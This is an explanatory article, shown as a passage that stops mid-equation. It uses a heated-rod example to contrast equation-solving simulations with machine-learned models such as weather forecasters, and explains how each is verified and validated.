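# Replacing simulation with statistical machine learning, and what it does to verification

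## Models that solve equations and models fitted to data

Scientists and engineers use computers to predict how physical systems behave, such as where a storm will go or how fast a glacier will slide. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists took up this method just after the Second World War. For most of the time since then, people have written down equations for the system and used a program to solve them approximately. In recent years a second approach has spread, led by weather forecasting. It adjusts a general-purpose function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes of many past cases. These programs often run much faster, but they are harder to check because engineers developed most of their checks for programs that solve equations.

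### A heated rod, solved on a grid

A small example shows the difference. Take a thin metal rod of length 1, with ice baths that hold both ends at temperature zero. A heater warms the rod along its length, by an amount f(x) at position x, and after a while the temperature u(x) settles. From then on, the heat that leaves any short piece of the rod must equal the heat that the heater puts into it. In units that make the metal's conductivity equal to 1, that balance reads

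−u″(x) = f(x) for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Here u″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. If the heating is f(x) = π² sin(πx), the exact answer is u(x) = sin(πx), which can be checked by differentiating twice. The temperature peaks at 1 in the middle of the rod.

A program cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so it keeps only a few. Cut the rod into four equal pieces of length h = 1/4. That leaves three unknown temperatures, u₁, u₂ and u₃, at the points 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. At each point the program estimates the bend of the curve from the two neighbouring values:

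(−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁) / h² = f(xᵢ)

With the numbers filled in, this gives three ordinary equations:

2u₁ − u₂ = 0.436
−u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃ = 0.617
−u₂ + 2u₃ = 0.436

Their solution is u₂ = 1.053 and u₁ = u₃ = 0.745, where the exact values are 1 and 0.707, so the computed rod is about 5% too hot. Using eight pieces instead of four reduces the error to 1.3%. The program has solved the three equations correctly, but their solution only approximates that of the original equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* makes the general point that people speak of simulations "solving" continuous equations, although a version on a grid can at best approximate the solution.

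A *simulation* is a program that computes a system's behaviour by approximately solving equations stated in advance. The rod is in a steady state, so one round of solving is enough. A weather simulation solves its equations repeatedly, computing each state of the atmosphere from the one before. In both cases, people write down the equations and the numerical method before the program runs, and anyone can read them.

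### The same rod, fitted to examples

Now suppose that, instead of writing down the heat balance, someone collects pairs, each consisting of a heating pattern and the temperatures it produced. The pairs might come from thermometers on a real rod or from many runs of a simulation.

A developer chooses a neural network, which is a long formula built from layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function applied after each layer. For this rod it could take in three numbers (the heating at the three points) and return three more (the temperatures there). The weights, also called parameters, start out random. The developer fixes the *architecture*, meaning the number and width of the layers, and a *loss function*, which scores how badly the network's outputs miss the recorded ones. A common choice is the mean squared error:

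L(w) = the average, over all pairs and points, of (predicted temperature − recorded temperature)²

*Training* is the search for weights w that make L small, usually by taking many small steps in directions that lower L. It produces a *learned model*, a function whose parameters were set by fitting it to examples. People specify the data, the architecture and the loss beforehand, but none of these includes a requirement that heat balance.

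Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, point out that squared error penalises overprediction and underprediction equally, so a model meant to capture large events may need an asymmetric loss instead. They also note that the usual training methods involve chance, so two runs with different random starts can end at different weights. They ask developers to report how much the error varies between runs.

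A low loss shows only that the network fits the examples it was trained on, so developers set some pairs aside as *test data* and measure the error on those. The test pairs usually come from the same source as the rest, so they share the *training distribution*, the range and frequency of conditions in the training data. A good test score is then evidence of accuracy only under similar conditions.

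The rod shows that a model can match all its training and test data and still be badly wrong on other inputs. If every heating pattern in the collection has the shape a·π² sin(πx), with the strength a between 0.5 and 2, the exact temperature is a·sin(πx), and dividing the heating at each point by π² reproduces every pair. This rule is also perfect on test data of the same shape. But if the rod is heated evenly, with f = 8 everywhere, the exact temperature is 4x(1 − x), which rises to 1 in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. The rule gives 8/π², or about 0.81, along the whole rod, even next to the ice. A trained network might not learn this particular rule, but the loss would not penalize it for doing so.

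Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, warn that results can worsen quickly far from the training data. They add that many learned models handle new cases only by interpolating between cases in their training data.

### Derived models, induced models and mixtures

Jakeman and colleagues describe the contrast as one between deduction and induction. A traditional modeller derives equations from conservation laws and known properties of the material. Machine learning induces a relationship from data, which may or may not be causal. The heat balance holds for every heating pattern, including even heating, but there was no reason to expect the division rule to hold beyond the examples.

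The contrast is less clear in large simulations than in the rod example, because large simulations contain many parts that nobody derived. Clouds are much smaller than a climate model's grid cells, so modellers use a simplified formula, with adjustable numbers, that links average cloudiness in a cell to average humidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists raindrop descent and the passage of radiation through the air as further cases. These formulas are an obvious place to put a learned component, and a simulation with some learned components is called a *hybrid model*. Jakeman and colleagues give examples from radiation transport and aerospace, along with networks that only supply a good first guess to a conventional solver.

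Some neural networks also mix the two approaches by training on an equation instead of examples. Their loss measures the *residual*, the amount by which a proposed answer fails to satisfy the governing equation. For the rod, the residual is f + u″. These networks' parameters still come from the same kind of search used to train other networks.

A *surrogate* is a model trained on a simulation's outputs to stand in for that simulation. Feldkamp and colleagues describe running the slow program as few times as possible and fitting a fast model to the results, which is worthwhile if the time saved exceeds the effort of training. This helps when somebody needs thousands of runs, for instance to find the best design or to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs.

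Jakeman and colleagues use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as their example. Researchers trained a network to predict the speed of the ice from its thickness and the friction at the glacier's base. The training data came from a simulation that already approximated the full equations of ice flow to reduce computation. A surrogate cannot correct the errors such approximations introduce. If it were trained perfectly on the four-piece rod program, it would reproduce that program's value of 1.053 for the middle of the rod.

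### Kinds of checking

Engineers check a simulation in two ways, through verification and validation. In the usual short definition, verification means checking whether the program solves the equations correctly, and validation means checking whether they are the correct equations. More careful definitions also divide verification into parts.

*Code verification* is checking that a program implements its stated method correctly. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching modules from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), explains that this requires a problem with a known solution. The rod is such a problem. When no known solution is available, a tester can manufacture one by choosing a temperature curve, differentiating it twice, and using the result as the heating. If the programmer had typed h instead of h², the computed middle temperature would be 4.2, and comparing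 it with the exact value of 1 would reveal the mistake.

A correct program can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid, such as the 1.053. *Solution verification* means estimating the numerical error in one computed answer from an actual application, where the exact answer is unknown. The most common method is to solve again on finer grids and see how the answer changes.

Unlike the two checks above, *validation* compares a model's predictions with the real system, for a stated use. A real rod also loses heat through its sides, which −u″ = f ignores, so a flawless program could still predict temperatures that are too high. That error may be harmless in a classroom but serious in a furnace. ASME gives the example of a traffic model meant for rush hour, which should be tested against rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning. The conditions that the measurements cover form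 the validation domain, and any model's prediction outside it is an extrapolation, whether the model was derived or learned.

Modellers usually *calibrate*, or tune, a model before validating it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with whatever the modeller compares it against. For the rod, the obvious parameter to adjust is the conductivity k in −k·u″ = f, if its exact value is unknown. Calibration closely resembles training, but Jakeman and colleagues distinguish the two. Training sets the network's weights. Calibration comes afterwards and keeps those weights fixed. For the glacier, it finds the friction at the base that best reproduces the measured speed of the ice. Data used for training or calibration cannot be reused for validation.

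Calibration can also hide errors. Suppose the true conductivity is 1, and an engineer tunes k in the four-piece program until the middle temperature matches a thermometer reading of 1.000 under the sine-shaped heating. The tuning gives k = 1.053. The match looks perfect because the wrong conductivity cancels the grid error. Under even heating with f = 8, the four-piece grid makes no error at its points, so nothing cancels the wrong conductivity, and the program predicts 0.95 where the truth is 1. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that verification and validation are not cleanly separable, because modellers sometimes choose equations partly to offset the errors of the numerical method. He does not conclude that the distinction is useless, and in the rod example the engineer needs it to explain what went wrong.

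Validation in the engineer's sense is easily confused with *cross-validation*, a machine learning term. In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. The result estimates how accurate the model is on data like the training data. For a surrogate, that means agreement with the simulation, not with physical measurements. The division rule would pass cross-validation with zero error. Jakeman and colleagues write that validation in the engineer's sense determines whether a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, and that it needs independent observations chosen with that purpose in mind.

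The remaining kind of checking comes from computer science and begins with a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what a system must do, independent of the system itself. A specification for the rod could be "if the heating is nowhere negative, no predicted temperature is below zero". A tester could try a million heating patterns without finding a violation, but infinitely many patterns would remain untested. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The dictionary entry *formal verification* (Shukla, 2004) lists the requirements for such a proof as a formal statement of the requirement, a formal model of the implementation, and exact rules of inference from one to the other.

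The proof that the division rule meets the specification takes one line, because dividing a nonnegative number by π² gives a nonnegative number. But the proof covers only the property written in the specification, and the rule is still wrong about the evenly heated rod.

A specification can also contain the physics. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) specifies the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions for an electrode in heart tissue. A small separate program checks answers from either a conventional solver or a neural network against that specification.

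### Checked against what?

Standards bodies use "verification" in at least two senses. ASME cautions that its sense differs from the one in systems engineering. NASA's definition is broader and covers compliance with requirements and specifications of any kind. The standards were developed around equation solvers. ASME (2026) lists eleven documents on verification and validation, none of them devoted to learned models, while NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard.

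In NASA's standard, a *referent* is whatever someone compares a model's results with, which may be the real system, a similar system, a theory or a more detailed simulation. The meaning of any claim that a model has passed a check depends on whether the referent was an equation, observations or a specification. For example, the surrogate that returns 1.053 for the middle of the rod has zero error against the simulation that trained it, but its result is 5% too high against the equation. It also satisfies the rule that temperatures must not fall below zero. Its error against a real rod is unknown until someone measures the rod's temperature.

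## Where learned models have taken over from simulation

The rod program did a single job, so a learned model could only replace the whole of it. Larger computations, such as weather forecasts, have stages. One program estimates the present state of the atmosphere from measurements, and another repeatedly computes the state a short time later until the forecast covers several days. Developers can replace either stage with a learned model, or only a small part of one. Engineers can still use their older checking methods on whatever part still solves equations.

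### Four degrees of replacement

Of the learned models, surrogates replace the least, because engineers keep the simulation and can run it again if they doubt an answer. The network that predicts the speed of the Humboldt Glacier works this way. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in engineering design, where surrogates stand in for fluid-flow and structural simulations. It lists two drawbacks of a surrogate, which are that it hides how the inputs produce the outputs and that it adds its own uncertainty and assumptions to those of the simulation.

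Other developers put a learned component inside a solver, as chemists do when they simulate molecules. Their program uses Newton's laws to move every atom a tiny step at a time, and at each step it needs the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take too long for large numbers of atoms, so chemists train a network on a limited set of those calculations. The network, called a learned *interatomic potential*, gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, from which the forces follow. The program calls the network at every step and still moves the atoms by Newton's laws.

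Many fluid simulations also solve a Poisson equation for the pressure at every step, which is the two- or three-dimensional version of the rod's −u″ = f. Some researchers have trained networks to solve it directly. Others use a network as a *preconditioner*, which transforms the equations so that a conventional solver needs fewer rounds. The solver can still compute the residual after each round and stop only when it is small enough, so a poor network slows the solver down but need not make the answer less accurate.

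Weather centres have gone further and replaced the whole forecast step. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) contains no equations of motion for the air, but it still starts from an estimate of the present weather supplied by a conventional system. An ECMWF prototype called AI-DOP does not need that estimate and forecasts from raw measurements without a physical model of the atmosphere.

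### Weather forecasting since 2022

A learned forecast model works on the state of the atmosphere, x(t), which is a long list of the temperatures, winds, humidities and pressures at every grid point and height at time t. The model is a function F, with weights w, that turns one state into a later one:

x(t + 6 hours) ≈ F_w(x(t))

Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that these models learn by predicting the state of the atmosphere at one recorded date from its state at the previous one. To make a forecast, the program applies F_w repeatedly, each time to its previous output. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 applications.

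The first models to attract wide attention came from technology companies. Nvidia's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather appeared in 2022, and Google dates GraphCast to November 2023. Lang and Magnusson count all three among the systems that showed learned models could match or exceed physical ones at making a single forecast.

ECMWF put AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physical models, including for tropical cyclone tracks, and about a thousandfold reduction in the energy needed to make a forecast. A 15-day forecast takes minutes. The 20% figure describes the best cases. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) gives a broader picture, with medium-range errors 5 to 15% lower for AIFS than for the IFS for most variables,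 both at the surface and higher up. ECMWF was evaluating its own model, but it also develops the IFS and has spent decades improving it. These scores don't show how AIFS performs in record-breaking conditions, or whether a small disturbance grows in it as it would in the real atmosphere.

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of slightly varied forecasts, and use the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty. ECMWF added a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20% for variables including surface temperature, but the learned ensemble has a coarser grid than the physical one.

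In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three systems. AIGFS makes a single forecast, like NOAA's physical Global Forecast System (GFS). AIGEFS is a learned ensemble, the counterpart of the physical ensemble GEFS. HGEFS is a hybrid that pools the 31 forecasts from each ensemble, for a total of 62.

A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS and takes about 40 minutes, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Jacob Carley, who leads the engineering branch at the centre that built the systems, told the public radio station WVTF in *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that a global physical forecast takes about two and a half hours and occupies up to about 200 computing nodes, whereas a learned forecast needs one or two. The reduction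 is therefore mostly in hardware, since the learned forecast still takes about a quarter as long as the physical one. Carley expects the learned models to run faster when NOAA moves them to graphics processors.

NOAA makes stronger claims about the accuracy of some of these systems than others. It says AIGFS predicts many large-scale features better than the GFS. Accounts differ on AIGEFS, which needs 9% of the computing of GEFS. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) cites early results in which AIGEFS extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, which would make a six-day forecast about as good as a five-day one used to be. WVTF quotes NOAA as calling AIGEFS's skill only "comparable" to that of GEFS. NOAA's clearest claim is that HGEFS outperforms both of the ensembles it combines on most major measures.

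Simple statistics suggest why mixing helps. Suppose a physical and a learned forecast have errors of the same variance σ², with correlation ρ between them. The error of their average then has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging halves the variance if the two models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but gains nothing if they always err together (ρ = 1). Physical models with similar equations tend to share mistakes, and a learned model may make different ones. Another reason, according to Carley, is that 62 forecasts represent the range of possible weather better than 31.

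Tropical cyclone forecasters have also adopted learned models. The US National Hurricane Center began using them in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims an extra day of warning, based on a paper in *Nature* in which three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's head of operations, told the newspaper that an individual model's predicted track can still change wildly from one run to the next, and that specialists have to judge which models to believe.

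### What learned models still take from physical ones

ECMWF and NOAA both kept their physical models running. Jacobs reports that a spokesperson for the US National Weather Service said the learned models supplement the physical ones and are not meant to replace them. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* takes the same position for Britain and calls the physical approach the foundation of the agency's forecasts and severe weather warnings. Caution is one reason for keeping the physical models. Another is that most learned models need them, both for training and to run.

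The link is the *analysis*, a centre's best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Measurements alone cannot supply it, since instruments leave large gaps over oceans and at many heights. Centres fill the gaps by *data assimilation*, which combines the measurements with a short physical forecast made a few hours earlier. Take one place where the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a measurement gives 13 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by the inverse square of its error yields

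(10 × 1 + 13 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 10.6 °C

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does something like this for the whole globe at once, using the model's equations to carry the correction to places without instruments. A *reanalysis* applies the same idea to past decades. Many developers train their models on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

A perfect surrogate for the four-piece rod program would repeat that program's 5% error, yet AIFS forecasts better than the physical model behind its training data. This is possible because the training data are analyses, which fresh measurements have corrected every few hours, while a five-day physical forecast has gone five days without correction. A learned model can therefore avoid some errors that build up in the physical one. Jacobs quotes Daryl Kleist, deputy director of NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, as saying that the new models owe much of their gain in skill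 to training on analysis data. But where measurements are sparse, an analysis consists mostly of the physical model's own output. If that model is persistently too warm there, the training data will be too warm as well, and a learned model can have low error on them and still be too warm.

Learned models still depend on physical models after training. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a research paper from Google, describes the leading learned models as trained on and started from analyses alone. A centre that shut down its physical model would soon have no analyses to start the learned one from. NOAA's 0.3% figure covers one forecast run and leaves out the work of producing the analyses. Kleist noted that the savings also do not count the energy spent on training.

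Google's newest weather model depends less on physics-based simulation but still uses its output. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, September 2026) describes a model that takes in live satellite images, makes a new forecast every hour and resolves some surface conditions to 5 kilometres, compared with 25 kilometres and six-hour steps for its predecessor. For temperature and humidity near the ground, it trains directly on weather station readings. Google still lists an ECMWF analysis among the model's inputs and ERA5 among its training data, although the announcement describes learning "directly from real-time observations". In its terms, Google also tells users never to rely on WeatherNext 3 alone where life or property is at stake.

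WeatherNext 3's rainfall scores depend heavily on which observations the forecasts are compared with. Google used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast's whole range of possibilities lies from what happened. For the early part of the forecast, the improvement over baseline models was up to 60% against IMERG, a NASA rainfall dataset derived from satellites, but only 10% against rain gauges. Google had also trained the model on IMERG, so the larger figure may partly reflect skill at reproducing that dataset, including its errors. However, a gauge measures rain at a single spot, which is hard for any gridded forecast to match.

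ECMWF's AI-DOP does without the analysis. In the early research, *GraphDOP* (2024) reported skilful forecasts from an ECMWF model trained on and started from observations alone. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes a prototype that now runs daily in real time, in two versions with grids of about 100 and 30 kilometres. The model steps through the latest 30 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft in five six-hour windows. It builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, advances it in time, and translates the result back into predicted measurements. ECMWF can produce a forecast within minutes of the last reading, and sees no basic obstacle to hourly or half-hourly updates.

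Ordinary data assimilation exposes faulty readings by comparing them with a short physical forecast. AI-DOP has no physical model and so lacks this check, but it must still handle gaps, delays and bad data as they arrive. ECMWF names real-time quality control and changes in the global observing system as difficulties. AI-DOP is still a prototype and so far uses only a limited subset of the available measurements. AIFS and the IFS still produce ECMWF's operational forecasts.

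### Speed claims for other equations

The weather results are unusually well tested, because learned and physical models forecast the same days and their forecasts can be checked against the weather that followed. Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. They found 82 papers that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard numerical method, and 76 of these claimed that the learned solver was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning that the comparison made the standard method look slower than it needed to be.

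McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose someone trains a network on a program that cuts the rod into 1,000 pieces, and the network's answers are 5% off. The network will probably be much faster than that program, but so is the four-piece program, which is also 5% off and has only three equations to solve. The fair comparison is therefore between the network and the four-piece program. The second rule is to choose an efficient standard method for the problem, since good ones can be orders of magnitude faster than poor ones. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they assumed it had, so the 79% figure is, if anything, too low.

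They also reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one widely cited case, the learned solver's advantage shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. In another case, a solver that its developers had reported as up to 80 times faster was slightly slower. Of the 76 papers, 14 made fair comparisons, and these tended to report smaller gains. Several of these 14 used a network only to help a conventional solver with the Poisson equation, for example as a preconditioner.

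Unfavourable results are rarely published, which makes the literature look even better. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 papers on networks trained on an equation's residual, a method that specialists know is slower than standard solvers at this task. Only five of the abstracts mentioned speed or computation required relative to standard methods, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts from papers that claimed to outperform those methods.

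The review stopped in April 2023, covered only fluid-related equations, and excluded weather and climate, so its 79% is not an estimate for AIFS or AIGFS. Its rule about equal accuracy still helps in interpreting NOAA's figures. AIGFS matches or beats the GFS on many large-scale features, and for those the 0.3% is a reasonable comparison, apart from what it leaves out. Carley told WVTF that the learned models are too coarse to capture how mountains shape local weather, so for that purpose an AIGFS run is not equivalent to a finer physical simulation.

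McGreivy later described in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* how he came to the subject. He had switched to machine learning in 2018 as a doctoral student in plasma physics, and the published solvers he tried to build on performed much worse than their papers claimed. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, presented by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, still lists weak baselines and reporting bias among the field's problems. It proposes shared datasets with standard scores and a hidden test set, so that developers cannot tune a model to the answers or pick the comparison after seeing the results.

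## How a simulation is checked, and what the checks leave open

McGreivy and Hakim's rule that a fair speed comparison needs equal accuracy can be applied only if somebody knows how accurate the standard solver is. Engineers can usually find this out for a program that solves equations on a grid, even when nobody can solve the problem exactly, by using mathematics that predicts how fast the error should shrink as the grid gets finer.

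### A rate predicted in advance

*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) ranks four tests of a program from weakest to strongest. In the first, an expert judges whether the output seems right. In the second, a tester measures the error against a known answer and decides whether it is small enough. The third, the *convergence* test, checks whether the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. The fourth, the *order-of-accuracy* test, checks whether the error shrinks at the predicted rate.

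In the rod program, the prediction comes from the formula that estimates the bend of the temperature curve from neighbouring points. A Taylor expansion shows what that formula really computes:

(−u(x−h) + 2u(x) − u(x+h)) / h² = −u″(x) − (h²/12)·u⁗(x) + smaller terms

Here u⁗ is the fourth derivative. The largest unwanted term is proportional to h², so halving the spacing h should divide the error by about four. The exponent, 2, is the method's *formal order of accuracy*. For the sine-shaped heating, the expansion also predicts the largest error, about π²h²/12, which is 0.00822 at a spacing of 0.1.

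When the program runs, its largest error is 0.00827 at a spacing of 0.1 and 0.00206 at 0.05. The *observed order* follows from the ratio:

p = ln(0.00827 / 0.00206) / ln(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 2.01

Suppose a programming mistake makes a loop stop one point early, leaving the last unknown temperature at zero. The largest error becomes 0.309 at a spacing of 0.1 and 0.156 at 0.05, so the observed order is 0.98. With a thousand pieces the error would be only about 0.003, and the temperature curve would look fine to an expert. The error keeps shrinking on finer grids, so the faulty program passes the convergence test. The mistake can be detected only from the observed order, which is about 1 when theory requires 2.

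The test is convincing because the expected rate comes from theory, before anyone runs the program. Roy points out, however, that a correct program can also miss the rate if the solution has sharp jumps or the grid is too coarse. Errors from rounding, or from stopping an iterative solver early, can also distort the measured rate, and he advises keeping both at least 100 times smaller than the grid error. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a toolkit for simulating plasmas, therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that any departure from the theoretical rate must come from errors or inconsistencies in the code.

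### Problems made to order

An order-of-accuracy test needs an exact solution, and few complicated equations have one. The exact solutions that do exist often fail to test part of the program. Roy's example is a fluid between two plates, one of which slides. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, so its second derivative is zero, and a program could compute the viscous forces wrongly without affecting the result.

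The *method of manufactured solutions*, which works for the plain rod, copes with harder equations too. Suppose the rod's conductivity rises with its temperature, so that the heat balance becomes

−((1 + u)u′)′ = f

Finding the temperature for a given heating is now harder, because the unknown u multiplies its own derivative. But a tester can choose the temperature first, say u = sin(πx), and put it into the left-hand side. Differentiating gives the heating that would produce it:

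f(x) = π²(sin(πx) − cos(2πx))

The tester feeds this f to the program on several grids and measures how quickly the computed temperatures approach sin(πx). The test concerns only the mathematics, so it doesn't matter that f is negative near the ends, which would physically mean cooling the rod there.

The tester must choose the temperature curve carefully. Roy recommends smooth functions whose derivatives do not vanish, and wants every term in the equation to have a similar size so that a mistake in any of them is visible. A program that ignores the end temperatures a user enters and always sets them to zero would pass with sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Using u = eˣ would reveal the mistake, because the ends should be at 1 and 2.72 and the error would not shrink.

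Researchers have used the method on large programs. Roy reports a test of two airflow programs, Premo and Wind, on five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Both should have been second-order. Premo's observed order settled at 2, while Wind's was slightly higher, and he thought finer grids would be needed to resolve the question. *OpenSBLI* (2016) describes software that writes its own solver code, and applies the test to six schemes with formal orders from 2 to 12. The twelfth-order results showed an anomaly, probably because the error was so small that rounding dominated it.

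### The error in a single answer

Passing these tests shows that the code does what it should, at least for the options tested. For solution verification, engineers often use *Richardson extrapolation*, which estimates the grid error in an answer from two runs. Lewis Fry Richardson used it to calculate the stresses in a masonry dam by hand.

For a second-order method, let T₁ be the answer at spacing h and T₂ the answer at 2h. If the leading error term dominates, then for some unknown constant g

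T₁ = exact + g·h²
T₂ = exact + 4g·h²

Subtracting gives T₂ − T₁ = 3g·h², so the error in T₁ is about (T₂ − T₁)/3. At the middle of the rod, the program gives 1.008265 at a spacing of 0.1 and 1.002059 at 0.05. The estimated error in the finer answer, calculated without using the exact temperature, is 0.00207, and the true error is 0.00206.

It assumed that the order is 2, which a third run can test. At a spacing of 0.025 the program gives 1.000514. The successive differences are 0.006206 and 0.001545, and their ratio is very close to four, as expected for order 2.

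The order matters because the same difference between two runs can correspond to quite different errors. If a method has order p and the spacings differ by a factor r, the divisor is rᵖ − 1 instead of 3. Roy gives the example of two answers that differ by 5%. With a third-order method and a halved spacing, the finer answer is off by about 0.7%. With a first-order method and a spacing reduced by a factor of only 1.5, it is off by about 9%. He says researchers sometimes report the 5% itself as the error, which is wrong in both cases.

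The estimate is also as likely to be too small as too large, so engineers often multiply it by a safety factor and report an uncertainty band. Patrick Roache, who proposed a standard way of doing this, recommends a factor of 3 if there are only two runs, and 1.25 if three runs confirm the expected order. Roy notes that experts still disagree about which factor would give 95% confidence.

One of Roy's examples is a simulation of the heat reaching the surface of a sharp cone in air moving at eight times the speed of sound. The estimated errors reached 8% on the coarsest of three grids and fell to about 0.5% on the finest. They shrank at the expected rate everywhere except around the point where the smooth flow turned turbulent. A simulation can therefore pass the check over most of a surface but fail it at a spot the engineer cares about.

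### What the tests miss

Richardson extrapolation works only on grids fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. On coarser grids it can be completely wrong. Suppose sixteen small heaters along the rod produce the heating f(x) = 16 sin²(16πx), which falls to zero between heaters. The exact temperature in the middle is 1. A program that divides the rod into four, eight or sixteen equal pieces samples the heating only at points where it is zero, so it computes a temperature of zero everywhere. All three runs agree, so the extrapolation estimates the error as zero. With 32 pieces, the computed temperature in the middle is 1.

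Anyone who plotted the heating would notice the problem, but in the atmosphere the small features are things like individual clouds, and nobody has plotted them in advance. Roy warns that when grids are far too coarse, the extrapolation may be no better than random, and no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

Tuned formulas, such as the one that links cloudiness to average humidity, cause a different problem. Suppose a modeller tunes the formula for cells 100 km wide and then halves the cell width. Humidity averaged over smaller cells varies more from cell to cell, so the old parameters may give the wrong amount of cloud, and the modeller may need to tune them again. If so, the finer run solves different equations from the coarser one, and the difference between the two answers no longer measures grid error alone. A tester can still switch the formula off and check the rest of the code,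 but this doesn't test the formula.

Rounding is harmless in the rod program at ordinary spacings. On extremely fine grids it eventually outweighs the grid error, as *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* explains, so refinement helps only up to a point. Rounding does more damage in *chaotic* systems, where tiny differences grow until they are as large as the system's normal variation. One example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole-number part". Starting from 1/3, the exact sequence alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, with an average of 1/2. An ordinary computer stores 1/3 to 53 binary digits, and its sequence reaches exactly 0 at the 54th step and stays there. A binary computer doubles numbers exactly, so the only error was in storing the starting value. Each extra binary digit would delay the drop to 0 by just one step.

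Most chaotic programs do not collapse like that, but their detailed answers still become meaningless after a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that results can depend even on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A tester can check convergence over a short period, before the differences grow, but after that can only compare statistics such as averages. *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)* (Coveney and Highfield, 2020) likewise treats reproducibility as a statistical matter, in which results should agree within stated error bars.

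Finally, the tests may not have reached every mistake. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a report by Salari and Knupp for Sandia National Laboratories, claims that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests also include mistakes that it cannot expose, such as code that wastes time but still computes the right temperatures. A more serious gap is that each option that changes the equations needs its own manufactured problem, and large programs have many options. Roy adds that the method generally requires changes to the code and that its use for shock waves was still a research question.

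NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, observes that software developers do a great deal of numerical testing but seldom carry out and document rigorous code verification. Outsiders may not be able to do that verification themselves. Coveney and Highfield cite a study of 402 papers whose results depended on code. The investigators could obtain and build the code within half an hour for only a third of the papers.

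### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Even if a solver is flawless, its equations may not describe the real system. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that for natural systems nobody can establish whether they do. They took "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is possible in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every premise is known. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for instance, depends on how easily water passes through rock that nobody has drilled, and on many assumptions that modellers cannot test separately.

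A model can agree with measurements and still be false. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Two errors in a model may cancel, and quite different models may fit the same data. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that successful predictions can support a model to some degree but never prove it, and that models are most useful for guiding further study.

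The rod shows that the point about different models is more than a logical possibility. Let a real rod lose heat through its sides in proportion to its temperature, so that

−k·u″ + b·u = f

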